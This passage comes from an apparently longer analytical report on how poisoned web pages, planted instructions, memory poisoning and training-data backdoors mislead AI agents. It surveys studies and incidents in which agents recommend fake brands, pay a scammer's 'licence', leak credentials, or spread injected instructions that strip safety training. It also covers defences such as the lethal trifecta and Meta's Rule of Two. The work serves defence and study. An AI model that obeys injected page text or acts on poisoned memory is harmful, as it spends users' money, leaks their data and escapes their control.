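More recent models still fail when the false pages are good enough. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, planted pages for fictitious consumer brands among about 72,000 real ones. They wrote three versions of each campaign, all with the same number of pages. The simplest only asserted that the product was good. The second worked the claim into natural-looking guides and reviews, and the most elaborate added ratings, certificates and user feedback.

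In runs where Claude Opus 4.8 saw a fake brand, it recommended one 29.7% of the time with the bare assertions, 38.6% with the natural-looking pages and 51.6% with the apparent evidence. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 33.3%, 47.6% and 46.8%. Kimi K3 showed no such rise and stayed between 32% and 38%.

These rates are surprisingly high next to the 0.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved in SearchGEO. The two studies tested different models. Bi and colleagues also asked only about consumer products, where SearchGEO's attacks also did well, and left out runs in which the agent never saw a fake brand. Sonnet's result comes from 264 particular attacks, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a property of Claude models.

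Bi and colleagues also recorded whether an agent checked a brand by searching for independent information about it and then opening a new page that the attacker hadn't planted. Under an ordinary prompt, agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they saw a fake brand. A warning about false pages raised this to 17%, but the warned agents still recommended a fake brand in 28.6% of runs with bare assertions and 38.6% of runs with apparent evidence. They checked equally often in both cases, so the extra failures must come from how they interpreted the evidence.

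### Rank and the number of sources

The studies seem to disagree about whether a false page needs a high rank, and whether several false pages work better than one. An experiment in *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) helps explain why. It tested small open models on questions about Wikipedia articles, after adding paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection and leaving the article with the right answer in place. The table shows how often each kind of agent went wrong, except in the row for Shah and Ozgur, who measured accuracy.

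| Study | Position in the results | Number of false pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Gemini-3-Flash only) | No significant effect | Repeats of one source: flat. One, two or three different-looking sources: 39%, 55%, 77% |
| Zhu and colleagues, open-source agents | First 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, last 64.5% | One 54.7%, three 61.0%, five 58.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research | Not tested | One 27%, three 54% |
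| Shah and Ozgur | Only the top position tested; large loss of accuracy | Only one page tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Not tested separately | One copy 29–48%, eight copies 58–66% |

The findings on rank conflict less than they appear to. Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents rely too heavily on the first result, but they never placed the false article lower down for comparison. The two studies that varied its position found little effect, but Chen and colleagues had only about 44 runs per position, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

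A page's position in search results matters a great deal if it determines whether the agent sees the page at all, but probably matters little once the page is on the list the agent receives, since a model can take in ten results at once. The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment received only the top three passages for each query, so eight copies of a false claim could fill those places and push out the article with the right answer. The share of runs that retrieved that article fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. Agents also stopped searching sooner. Search-R1, for example, went from 2.49 searches per question to about 1.9 because the copies appeared to settle the matter.

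When the agents retrieved the right article, eight copies misled them in 25% to 34% of cases, about as often as a single copy did. When they didn't retrieve it, the rate was 70% to 85%. The copies misled these small models mainly by keeping them from retrieving the right article. That can't fully explain the errors of larger models, since GPT-5 sometimes read the truthful articles and still chose the false figure.

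The effect of additional sources seems to depend on the alternatives to the false claim. An invented password manager competes with several famous ones, so a single page recommending it is weak support and a second source helps. The invented setting in the chemistry program answers a specialised question that may have no other answer on the web, so one document that looks like a research paper may be enough. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues' open-source agents were already adopting the false conclusion at close to their maximum rate after the first document. It doesn't explain why Gemini Deep Research, given the same tasks, adopted the false conclusion twice as often with three documents as with one. That system received the documents as files supplied by the user, not as search results, and may have treated them differently.

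Repetition also means different things in different studies. Chen and colleagues found that repeating one institutional source had no further effect, while adding sources that looked different had a large effect. Those sources only appeared independent, because they all came from the same imaginary attacker.

### Whether the agent finds the false page

SearchGEO, MisKnow-Agent and Synthetic Web all assume that the attacker has already placed the false page in the agent's search results. Chen and colleagues direct each agent's first search to a list that contains the planted pages. Zhu and colleagues add their documents to the agent's search results, and Shah and Ozgur insert the false article at the top. On the open web, the chance that an attack works is the chance that the agent retrieves the page multiplied by the chance that it then adopts the claim. These studies mainly measure the chance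 of adoption.

In Zhu and colleagues' main test, WebThinker with the model Intern-S1-Pro retrieved at least one planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% overall. The other five combinations of agent and model retrieved one in 92% to 98% of tasks. These high figures come from documents that the researchers wrote for the task and placed in the agent's own search system, whereas a shop on the real web has to compete with every other page about water filters.

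Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9" and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials about it on the web. When asked to recommend a health bracelet, several chatbots then listed Apollo-9 among their top choices. This single staged case shows that a fictitious product can reach real users through ordinary search, but not how often this happens.

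### Three sources, or one source three times

An agent that finds three pages in agreement has good reason to be confident only if the pages are independent. Suppose it starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a filter fits. Suppose also that a page is three times likelier to say that the filter fits if this is true than if it is false. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so three independent pages give

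1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or odds of 27 to 1, which is a probability of 27/28, about 96%.

Now suppose that two of the pages copied the other without checking it. Once the original exists, the copies will appear whether or not the filter fits, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The calculation becomes

1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 3/4, or 75%.

An agent that treats the copies as independent estimates a 1 in 28 chance of being wrong in such cases, when the actual chance is 1 in 4.

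Real sources often fall between these extremes. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which also has to combine correlated evidence, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Two different newspapers that relied on one news agency would give him somewhat more evidence, but less than two that had investigated separately. If each copying site in the filter example did a little checking, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds would be 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

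A deliberate attack is worse than careless copying. A fraudster will claim on three pages that the filter fits, whether or not it does, so even the first page has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Some models treat copies of a report much like independent confirmations. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models news reports with false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports under the names of different outlets. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%. Much of the increase depended on the different outlet names. When all three copies came from a single outlet, phi4 accepted 62% of the claims and Llama accepted none. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose only from 64% to 76% with identical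 copies, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently.

Metales and colleagues then added a note that the three identical reports were reprints of one wire story. This made little difference to phi4 and Llama, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the claims altogether. This was an overcorrection, because three reprints are as much evidence as one report, and the same model had accepted 64% of the claims based on one report. It had no way to tell true claims about invented people from false ones, so the same caution would lead it to reject accurate reports too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) similarly notes that an instruction about shared sources can make a model discount evidence that isn't a copy.

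An agent will often encounter copied articles even when no attacker is involved. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many possible matches. This kind of comparison also misses reworded copies. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the software linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

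## How one corrupted page comes to affect many agents

Experiments that place a bad page directly in an agent's search results can't show how often agents encounter such pages during ordinary tasks, or whether a single page can mislead thousands of agents at once. Researchers have begun to count hostile pages on the live web, but so far they have mostly counted planted instructions, which are easier to search for than false claims.

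### Counting planted instructions

The largest count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), taken from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases that could signal a planted instruction, such as variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then removed false positives, such as tutorials about prompt injection, often judging similar matches as a group. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000.

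Few of the people who plant instructions seem to write their own. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instances found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387, and grouped them all by wording. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared on 373 hosts. Another, an instruction to write a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so a single operator with a large site can greatly increase the page count.

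Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances themselves, more than half of them in response headers. Another 17.6% appeared in job advertisements, marketplace listings and similar contributions, and 1.8% in comments and other user posts. By these numbers, the water filter agent is more likely to encounter a planted instruction from a shop's owner than from a stranger who left a comment. However, Common Crawl leaves out many of the platforms where strangers write the most.

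Many of these operators were trying to disrupt, deter or detect AI systems, not to steal. In the combined dataset, 8,894 instructions aimed to disrupt the model, nearly all by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal details or copyrighted work, and 3,096 tried to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Only 1,040 promoted content or a product, and 13 tried to extract secrets. Some instructions had more than one purpose. A publisher who hides an instruction against copying may have a fair grievance, but an agent that follows it can still fail its user.

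Some of these instructions have been online for a long time. Of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections are durable, but their sample excluded any that sites had removed before October 2025. By January 2026, about 34% of the instructions in ordinary HTML elements had disappeared, although some sites may just have hidden them from the researchers' automated browser.

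Google's security researchers ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. They searched for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise may have started from a very small number. Three months is also too short to establish a growth rate.

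Most of what the researchers found was crude. Some site owners had planted hidden commands to delete all the files on the reader's computer, which the researchers thought unlikely to work, and the few attempts at data theft looked like experiments. They saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. The most worrying find may be an elaborate instruction to promote a business, which seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank highly). If such tools start to include prompt injection, a shop owner could plant an instruction without knowing how the technique works. The security company Forcepoint reported its own examples from live sites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

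### What the scans can't find

Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they searched for known phrases, a method that finds only attackers who use them. Their scan can miss instructions that are in other languages, disguised or inside images. It also misses cloaking, in which a server recognises a visiting agent and sends it a different page from the one people and ordinary crawlers receive. They report that 99% of the instructions they found try to replace the model's task outright, but this partly reflects how they searched, since many of their search phrases are orders to do that. The scan would probably miss a polite suggestion that fits the user's task, like the one that kept a shopping assistant focused on a seller's product.

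Common Crawl also misses most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers. Google says that people have observed prompt injections on social media and that it will study them separately. An agent that works in its user's own accounts may spend much of its time on these sites.

The scans also can't detect false evidence. A page that lists the wrong part number contains no telltale phrase to search for, so software could catch the error only by checking it against the correct number. The estimate of eight pages per million therefore covers only one crude kind of planted text, and the share of pages that would mislead an agent could be far higher.

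### A payment scam in the search results

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that were more deliberate. Paganini (2026) covered the security company's findings in early July 2026 in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*.

The first campaign used a website that posed as documentation for a made-up add-on to the programming language Python. Its owner had filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly when people or agents searched for help installing the add-on. In hidden text, the owner told AI agents that buying a $3 developer licence would fix an error. The same claim appeared in the page's structured data, a machine-readable description that search engines use and that some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The page also showed the payment options to human visitors, so it could deceive programmers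 too.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money could move. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received real payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Zscaler did not confirm that any agent outside the test had paid.

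The second campaign copied a cryptocurrency service's website under a similar domain name and added hidden text declaring the copy to be the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when the test agent also had the real site's content. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the copy. An attacker who controls which pages rank highly can make the agent less likely to retrieve the real site.

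### An illustrative estimate of exposure

Suppose an agent reads 100 pages per errand, drawn at random from a web like the one in the archive. If eight pages in a million contain a planted instruction, the chance of reading at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000008)^100 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%.

In ten million such errands, agents would meet an instruction on about 8,000. If they obeyed 1% of the time, which is within the range observed in summarising models, they would take about 80 wrong actions. These numbers are illustrative, and most of the 80 actions would be harmless. Only about 9% of the affected pages in the combined dataset promote something, so in perhaps seven of the 80 cases the page would push the agent towards a product.

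The estimate could be too low because the scans undercount injections. For an agent that starts from a search, it could be too high, because search engines favour popular sites, and Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular domains than further down the ranking. Shopping and job sites had higher rates even among popular domains. The affected pages are also clustered, with an average of 34 per host, so an agent that browses one affected site may read several of them, while most tasks encounter none.

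The largest error comes from assuming that agents read at random. An agent that needs a water filter reads pages about water filters, and an attacker can write a page for that search. In the public test of help pages in *The Long Con on the Web*, the coding agent retrieved the new page in 46 of 56 tasks (82%), about a thousand times the 0.08% chance for random reading. Each new page addressed one specialised task, so it had less competition than a page about water filters would have.

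The table combines these chances with two rates at which agents act on a bad page. One is the assumed 1% for planted instructions, and the other is the 14.2% average that Chen and colleagues found in SearchGEO for a single page with forged authority. A wrong action here includes a wrong recommendation.

| How the agent comes to the page | Errands | Chance of reading it | Chance of acting on it | Wrong actions |
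|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading, planted instruction | 10 million | 0.08% | 1% | about 80 |
| Random reading, forged authority | 10 million | 0.08% | 14.2% | about 1,140 |
| Targeted search, planted instruction | 10,000 | 82% | 1% | about 80 |
| Targeted search, forged authority | 10,000 | 82% | 14.2% | about 1,170 |

The row for random reading with forged authority is based on the assumption that such pages are as common as planted instructions, but no scan has measured how common they are. The targeted rows are based on the assumption that everyone's agent runs much the same search. With these inputs, a page that ranks well for one popular question does as much harm in ten thousand errands as the scattered injections do in ten million. The share of bad pages across the web is therefore a poor guide to the risk to a particular errand.

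An attacker can also repeat the method across subjects. The operator behind the fake Python documentation had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites, on subjects including restaurant bookings, visa applications and limited-edition trainers.

### Why failures that strike together are worse

An average number of wrong actions leaves out whether they happen one at a time or all together. Imagine 10,000 agents that each run one errand a day, and suppose each errand fails with probability 0.001. The average is ten failures a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is

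√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.2.

Most days would then have between seven and 13 failures, and almost every day would have at least one. The company that runs the agents would see the problem in its first week and could estimate what it costs.

Now suppose that all 10,000 agents share whatever causes the failure, so that either all of them fail or none do. The average is still ten a day. The standard deviation is now

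10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316,

because on 999 days out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day every agent fails. The company would have about a 69% chance of getting through its first year without a single failure, and its records would suggest that the agents were perfectly safe.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents, *N* the number of agents and *p* the probability of failure, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

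*N* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01, too weak to notice in any pair of agents, raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. The increase is this large because *N* multiplies the correlation, so with ten agents the same correlation would barely change the standard deviation.

A failure is systemic when it affects many agents at once through a shared cause. Agents can share a model, the software around it, a search engine or a page. Two agents that share all of these, and whose users ask for the same filter, work from nearly identical contexts and will tend to make the same mistake. They won't always, because users phrase requests differently and the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. The repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed this kind of correlation, since their outcomes depended partly on the model's situation.

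### Do different models make different mistakes?

If models from different companies failed independently, using a mixture of them would limit the damage from one bad page. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

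Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often with one another, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Companies that each choose the best available model may therefore get less variety than the number of suppliers suggests.

The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers in a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others, and two strangers would also tend to pick the same ones. The study measures which wrong answer two models give when both fail. It doesn't directly measure how often they fail on the same question, which is what ρ describes.

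In another experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each use a model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got none. Some of this increase is appropriate, since every model should rank a poor match for the job low. But the result also means that an applicant whom one model undervalues can't count on the next model to rate them accurately. Similarly, if one shopping agent wrongly dismisses an honest small shop, other agents could dismiss it too.

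Shared errors also make a second model less useful as a check. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Someone who asks a second model to check the part number will therefore catch fewer errors than if the two models erred independently.

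*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, but they are harder to interpret. It compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82. The study warns that some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Also, each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two models' errors on the same question share the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters guess at random, independently of each other and of the events, and their guesses have a standard deviation of 0.25. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. A correlation of that size therefore doesn't by itself show that the models reason alike.

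None of this research tested planted web pages, but SearchGEO did and found large differences between models. The payment scam that Zscaler reported worked on only four of 26 models. A mix of models probably limits how far some attacks spread, but it helps much less if most users choose the same popular model and that model is vulnerable.

### When correct decisions add up to a failure

Agents can also do harm together even when each one acts sensibly on accurate information. *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies the ways web content can be used against agents. One class, "systemic traps", works through the behaviour of many agents. In a congestion trap, the attacker broadcasts a signal that sends similar agents after the same scarce resource. For example, a post about a real but very small stock of cheap filters could send thousands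 of agents to the shop's website in the same minute and crash it.

In another kind, the interdependence cascade, one agent's action changes the environment, other agents treat the change as new information, and their reactions change the environment further. The paper's example is a fabricated financial report that makes some trading agents sell. Their sales push the price down, which leads other agents to sell, including some that never saw the report. A correct warning about the report may come too late for those agents, because the price they are reacting to really has fallen.

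### From one page to a saved memory

A bad page can also affect many of an agent's errands if the agent saves what it reads. The filter agent's note about the small shop is one example.

1. The agent reads the shop's page, which falsely claims that its filter fits the user's refrigerator.
2. It summarises what it has found, keeping the claim but dropping its source.
3. The agent's code saves the summary in a memory store, usually with an embedding, in this case a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole note.
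4. Six months later, the user asks for another filter. The code computes an embedding of the request, finds the notes with the closest embeddings and adds their text to the context.
5. The model reads the note as part of its own record of an earlier purchase, skips the search and orders the filter.

By the last step, the shop may have corrected its page or gone out of business, and a check of the web would then find nothing wrong. The note also reaches the model from memory instead of from a web page, so software that inspects web pages will miss it unless the developer has thought to cover memory too.

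The attacker needs to succeed only once, when the agent writes the note to memory. The note can then influence every later task that retrieves it. According to Franklin and colleagues, this persistence distinguishes attacks on memory from planted text that affects a single session. If several people share the memory, as employees might when an agent draws on a company's internal wiki, one person's task can corrupt the others' results.

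Franklin and colleagues summarise a 2024 attack called AgentPoison, in which researchers placed a few poisoned records directly in an agent's memory, designed so that the agent would retrieve them whenever a request contained a certain trigger phrase. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, although the poisoned records made up less than 0.1% of the memory, and the agent behaved almost normally otherwise. But the attack required write access to the memory and a way to get the trigger phrase into the user's request, and a dishonest shop would normally have neither.

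MINJA, which Shen Dong and colleagues published in 2025, removed the need for write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that stores all its users' past requests in one shared memory. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to store misleading reasoning, for example about a particular patient's records, and gradually shortens the questions until they look innocent. When another user asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the stored reasoning as an example and follows it. More than 95% of the malicious records entered the memory, and about 70% of the later attacks succeeded.

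These rates probably overstate the danger in a memory that is already in use. A 2026 follow-up, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory-Based LLM-Agents*, found the attack much less effective when the memory already contained legitimate records, which compete with the malicious ones for retrieval. MINJA's attacker also talks to the agent directly, whereas the shop can only wait for the agent to read its page and save something from it. The shop doesn't need a trigger phrase, though, because a note about water filters will come up whenever the user asks for a water filter.

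### Poisoned training data

A page can enter a model's training data as well as its context. If it enters the training data, it may affect every agent that uses the model, including agents that never open the page.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed, without corrupting anyone's model, that outsiders could get material into widely used datasets. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain's registration lapses, a new owner can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 spent on lapsed domains would have been enough to control 0.01% of two large datasets. They also noted that Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so a vandal could edit an article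 just before it is copied, and the copy would keep the edit even if an editor reversed it minutes later.

Whether 0.01% is a lot depends on how much poisoned text an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly the same as models and their training data grow. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough for every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

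An attacker could easily write 250 web pages, but the experiment leaves several steps untested. Its largest models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. A shop would want something subtler, such as a lasting preference for its filters that appears without any trigger phrase, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for that. The shop's pages would also have to get through the filtering that developers apply to web text before training, and the effect would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Even so, the experiment suggests that a larger training set doesn't protect a model by diluting the poisoned documents.

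Poisoned training data can push the correlation between agents in the earlier calculation close to its maximum, because agents on the same model share the defect wherever they search. The defect lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

### When one agent misleads another

Agents also read what other agents write. If the filter agent posts a recommendation, emails a supplier's agent or adds to a shared document, its mistake becomes part of another agent's context. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that includes an instruction to pass it on.

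A simple model from epidemiology shows when such text will spread. If each compromised agent passes the text to 20 others that haven't seen it, and each of them is compromised with probability *q*, then one compromised agent produces *R* = 20*q* new ones on average. If *q* is 1%, *R* is 0.2, and the outbreak soon dies out after compromising an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 agents, including the first. If *q* is 10%, *R* is 2, and the number of new cases doubles each round until there are no more agents that haven't seen the text. The numbers are illustrative, but the threshold at *R* = 1 is a general feature of such models. Better resistance to injection can therefore reduce the number of cases far more than proportionally, as the tenfold reduction in *q* does here.

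Laboratory experiments confirm that corruption can spread this way. Franklin and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a manipulated image was placed in one agent's memory. The agents passed it on in paired conversations until almost all of them had abandoned their safety training. In another 2024 study, by Cohen and colleagues, instructions in an email copied themselves from one AI email assistant to the next and leaked private data.

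*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a less scripted test. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own files. Some researchers behaved normally and others tried to cause trouble. The eleven case studies include instances of unsafe behaviour spreading from one agent to another. The agents were connected to real services, which makes the result more convincing than a simulation, but the study is exploratory and does not report how often this spread occurs.

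### Cascades observed and cascades predicted

Franklin and colleagues call systemic traps "a more theoretical attack surface" that they expect to emerge as more agents trade and work with one another. According to The Decoder, Franklin wrote on X when the paper came out that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The two statements are compatible only if a small experiment or a simulation counts as proof of concept. Neither a small experiment nor a simulation is evidence that a bad page has already set off a cascade among agents in everyday use.

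The paper's main historical precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices. One large automated sell order led high-speed trading programs to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. As buyers withdrew, the programs reacted to the same falling prices and drove them down further, faster than people could respond. These programs did not use language models, so the crash shows that automated systems can amplify one another's reactions but not that shopping or research agents will. Trading programs all track the same prices and respond within a fraction of a second, whereas agents that buy household goods react to one another slowly, if at all. A cascade among them would need a closer connection, such as a shared memory or a marketplace that adjusts its prices to their orders.

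It is easier for a single source to mislead several systems separately than for an error to keep spreading from agent to agent, and it has happened outside the laboratory. The chatbots that recommended the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker all drew on the same planted material, so they didn't need to communicate with one another. Investigators staged that case, and it led to bad recommendations but no recorded purchases. Even so, it is direct evidence for the common cause that Raghavan and Schneier's claim of web-scale failure depends on. The evidence for self-sustaining spread between agents still comes from experiments.

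## How each added tool widens the possible harm

The harm a corrupted page can cause a user depends on what the agent can do after reading it. An agent that only answers questions might recommend the wrong water filter, but the user could still notice before buying it. With a payment tool, the agent can buy the wrong filter itself. With access to email, it can also send the user's private messages to whoever wrote the page.

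### Counting routes from reading to acting

A route is a pair made up of one reading channel and one acting tool. Bad content enters through the channel and leads the agent to misuse the tool. An agent with *s* reading channels and *k* acting tools has *s* × *k* routes.

Suppose the filter agent starts with two channels that bring in content, a search engine and a page reader, and one tool that acts, a payment tool. This gives it 2 × 1 = 2 routes from content to action. Memory is both a channel and an acting tool, because the agent saves notes and later reads them back into its context. Adding memory gives the agent three channels and two acting tools, or 3 × 2 = 6 routes.

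The user then connects an email account so that the agent can find old receipts and write to shops. The agent now has 4 × 3 = 12 routes. A search result, a page or a saved note can lead it to send an email, and an incoming email can lead it to pay, save a note or send another email. In general, a tool that both reads and acts adds

(*s* + 1)(*k* + 1) − *sk* = *s* + *k* + 1

routes, so the same tool adds more exposure to an agent that already has many others. Such tools are common. The iCloud Mail plugin that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in October 2026 can search and read a user's mail, manage drafts and send messages, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026).

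Routes differ greatly in severity, so the count alone doesn't measure risk. If the chances are small, the expected harm per errand is roughly

*H* = Σ *a*ᵢ *q*ᵢⱼ *L*ⱼ,

summed over all routes. Here *a*ᵢ is the chance that harmful content arrives through channel *i*, *q*ᵢⱼ is the chance that it leads the agent to misuse tool *j*, and *L*ⱼ is the resulting loss. An agent's reach is the set of routes it has and the losses they can cause. Its judgement is its ability to keep the *q*s low by recognising bad content and not acting on it.

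The losses can also depend on which combination of tools an agent has. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) describes demonstrations that the security company Zenity gave at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In one, access to email made access to login pages far more dangerous, because a hijacked Claude browser extension waited for one-time passcodes to arrive in the user's email and then used them to log in to the accounts they protected.

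Permissions can limit the harm an agent can do. A spending limit reduces the possible loss from the payment tool, and removing the tool prevents any payment through it. It is harder to block only one source of payments, for example by allowing those the user requests but not those prompted by a shop's page, because the agent's code receives a request to pay without information about which text in the context led the model to make it. A page that can't trigger a payment directly can also cause the agent to save a false claim in a note that later leads to one.

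### The lethal trifecta

An agent is especially dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, because together these let an attacker steal data (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

The filter agent may have all three even without email. It knows the user's home address, reads strangers' pages and can open URLs. A page could contain a planted instruction to open a link on the shop's server with the home address added to the end. The server logs every URL that visitors request, so the shop's owner could read the home address there. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can leak data this way, even if it only loads an image. A page reader that can open any link is therefore also an acting tool, which gives the filter agent nine routes rather than six before the user connects email.

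Coding agents have the same weakness. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. PromptArmor hid one-pixel text on a web page that looked like a guide to connecting two pieces of software. The agent read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them by opening a malicious site in its browser.

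Companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, because they can't reliably make the model ignore the instruction. That works when one company controls all the tools, but when users combine tools from different suppliers, no single supplier can see that the combination is unsafe. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises users to avoid combining the three abilities.

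### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta describes data theft, but the dishonest filter shop mainly wants a sale. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm by broadening the third ability to include changing anything outside the model. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session:

- processing untrustworthy input
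- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing state or communicating externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. The filter agent reads the open web, holds a stored card and can pay, so the user would have to approve the purchase. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that asks for confirmation before every booking or deposit. The assistant also opens only links from trusted sources, never ones it has built itself, which blocks the leak through a web address.

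Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice. It acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. But Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reports that the original diagram labeled every overlap between two abilities "Safe". Willison objected in November 2025 that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even if it has no private data.

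The objection is right, and each of the other pairs also leaves room for an integrity failure.

| Ability removed | What the agent can't do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read a stranger's page | The refrigerator maker's genuine page lists an outdated part, and the agent orders it |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Misuse the user's card or address | The agent posts the shop's false claim on a public forum, where people and other agents read it |
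| Changing state or communicating | Pay or send anything | The agent recommends the wrong filter, and the user buys it |

Meta also allows an agent to switch abilities partway through a session. The agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The switch prevents data theft, but what the agent read on the web stays in its context and can distort its work in those systems.

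Human approval has a similar gap. A user will probably stop an order for ten filters, but an order for one filter at a fair price looks fine even if the part number is wrong. The user is unlikely to check the number, because they delegated the errand to avoid looking up part numbers.

### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

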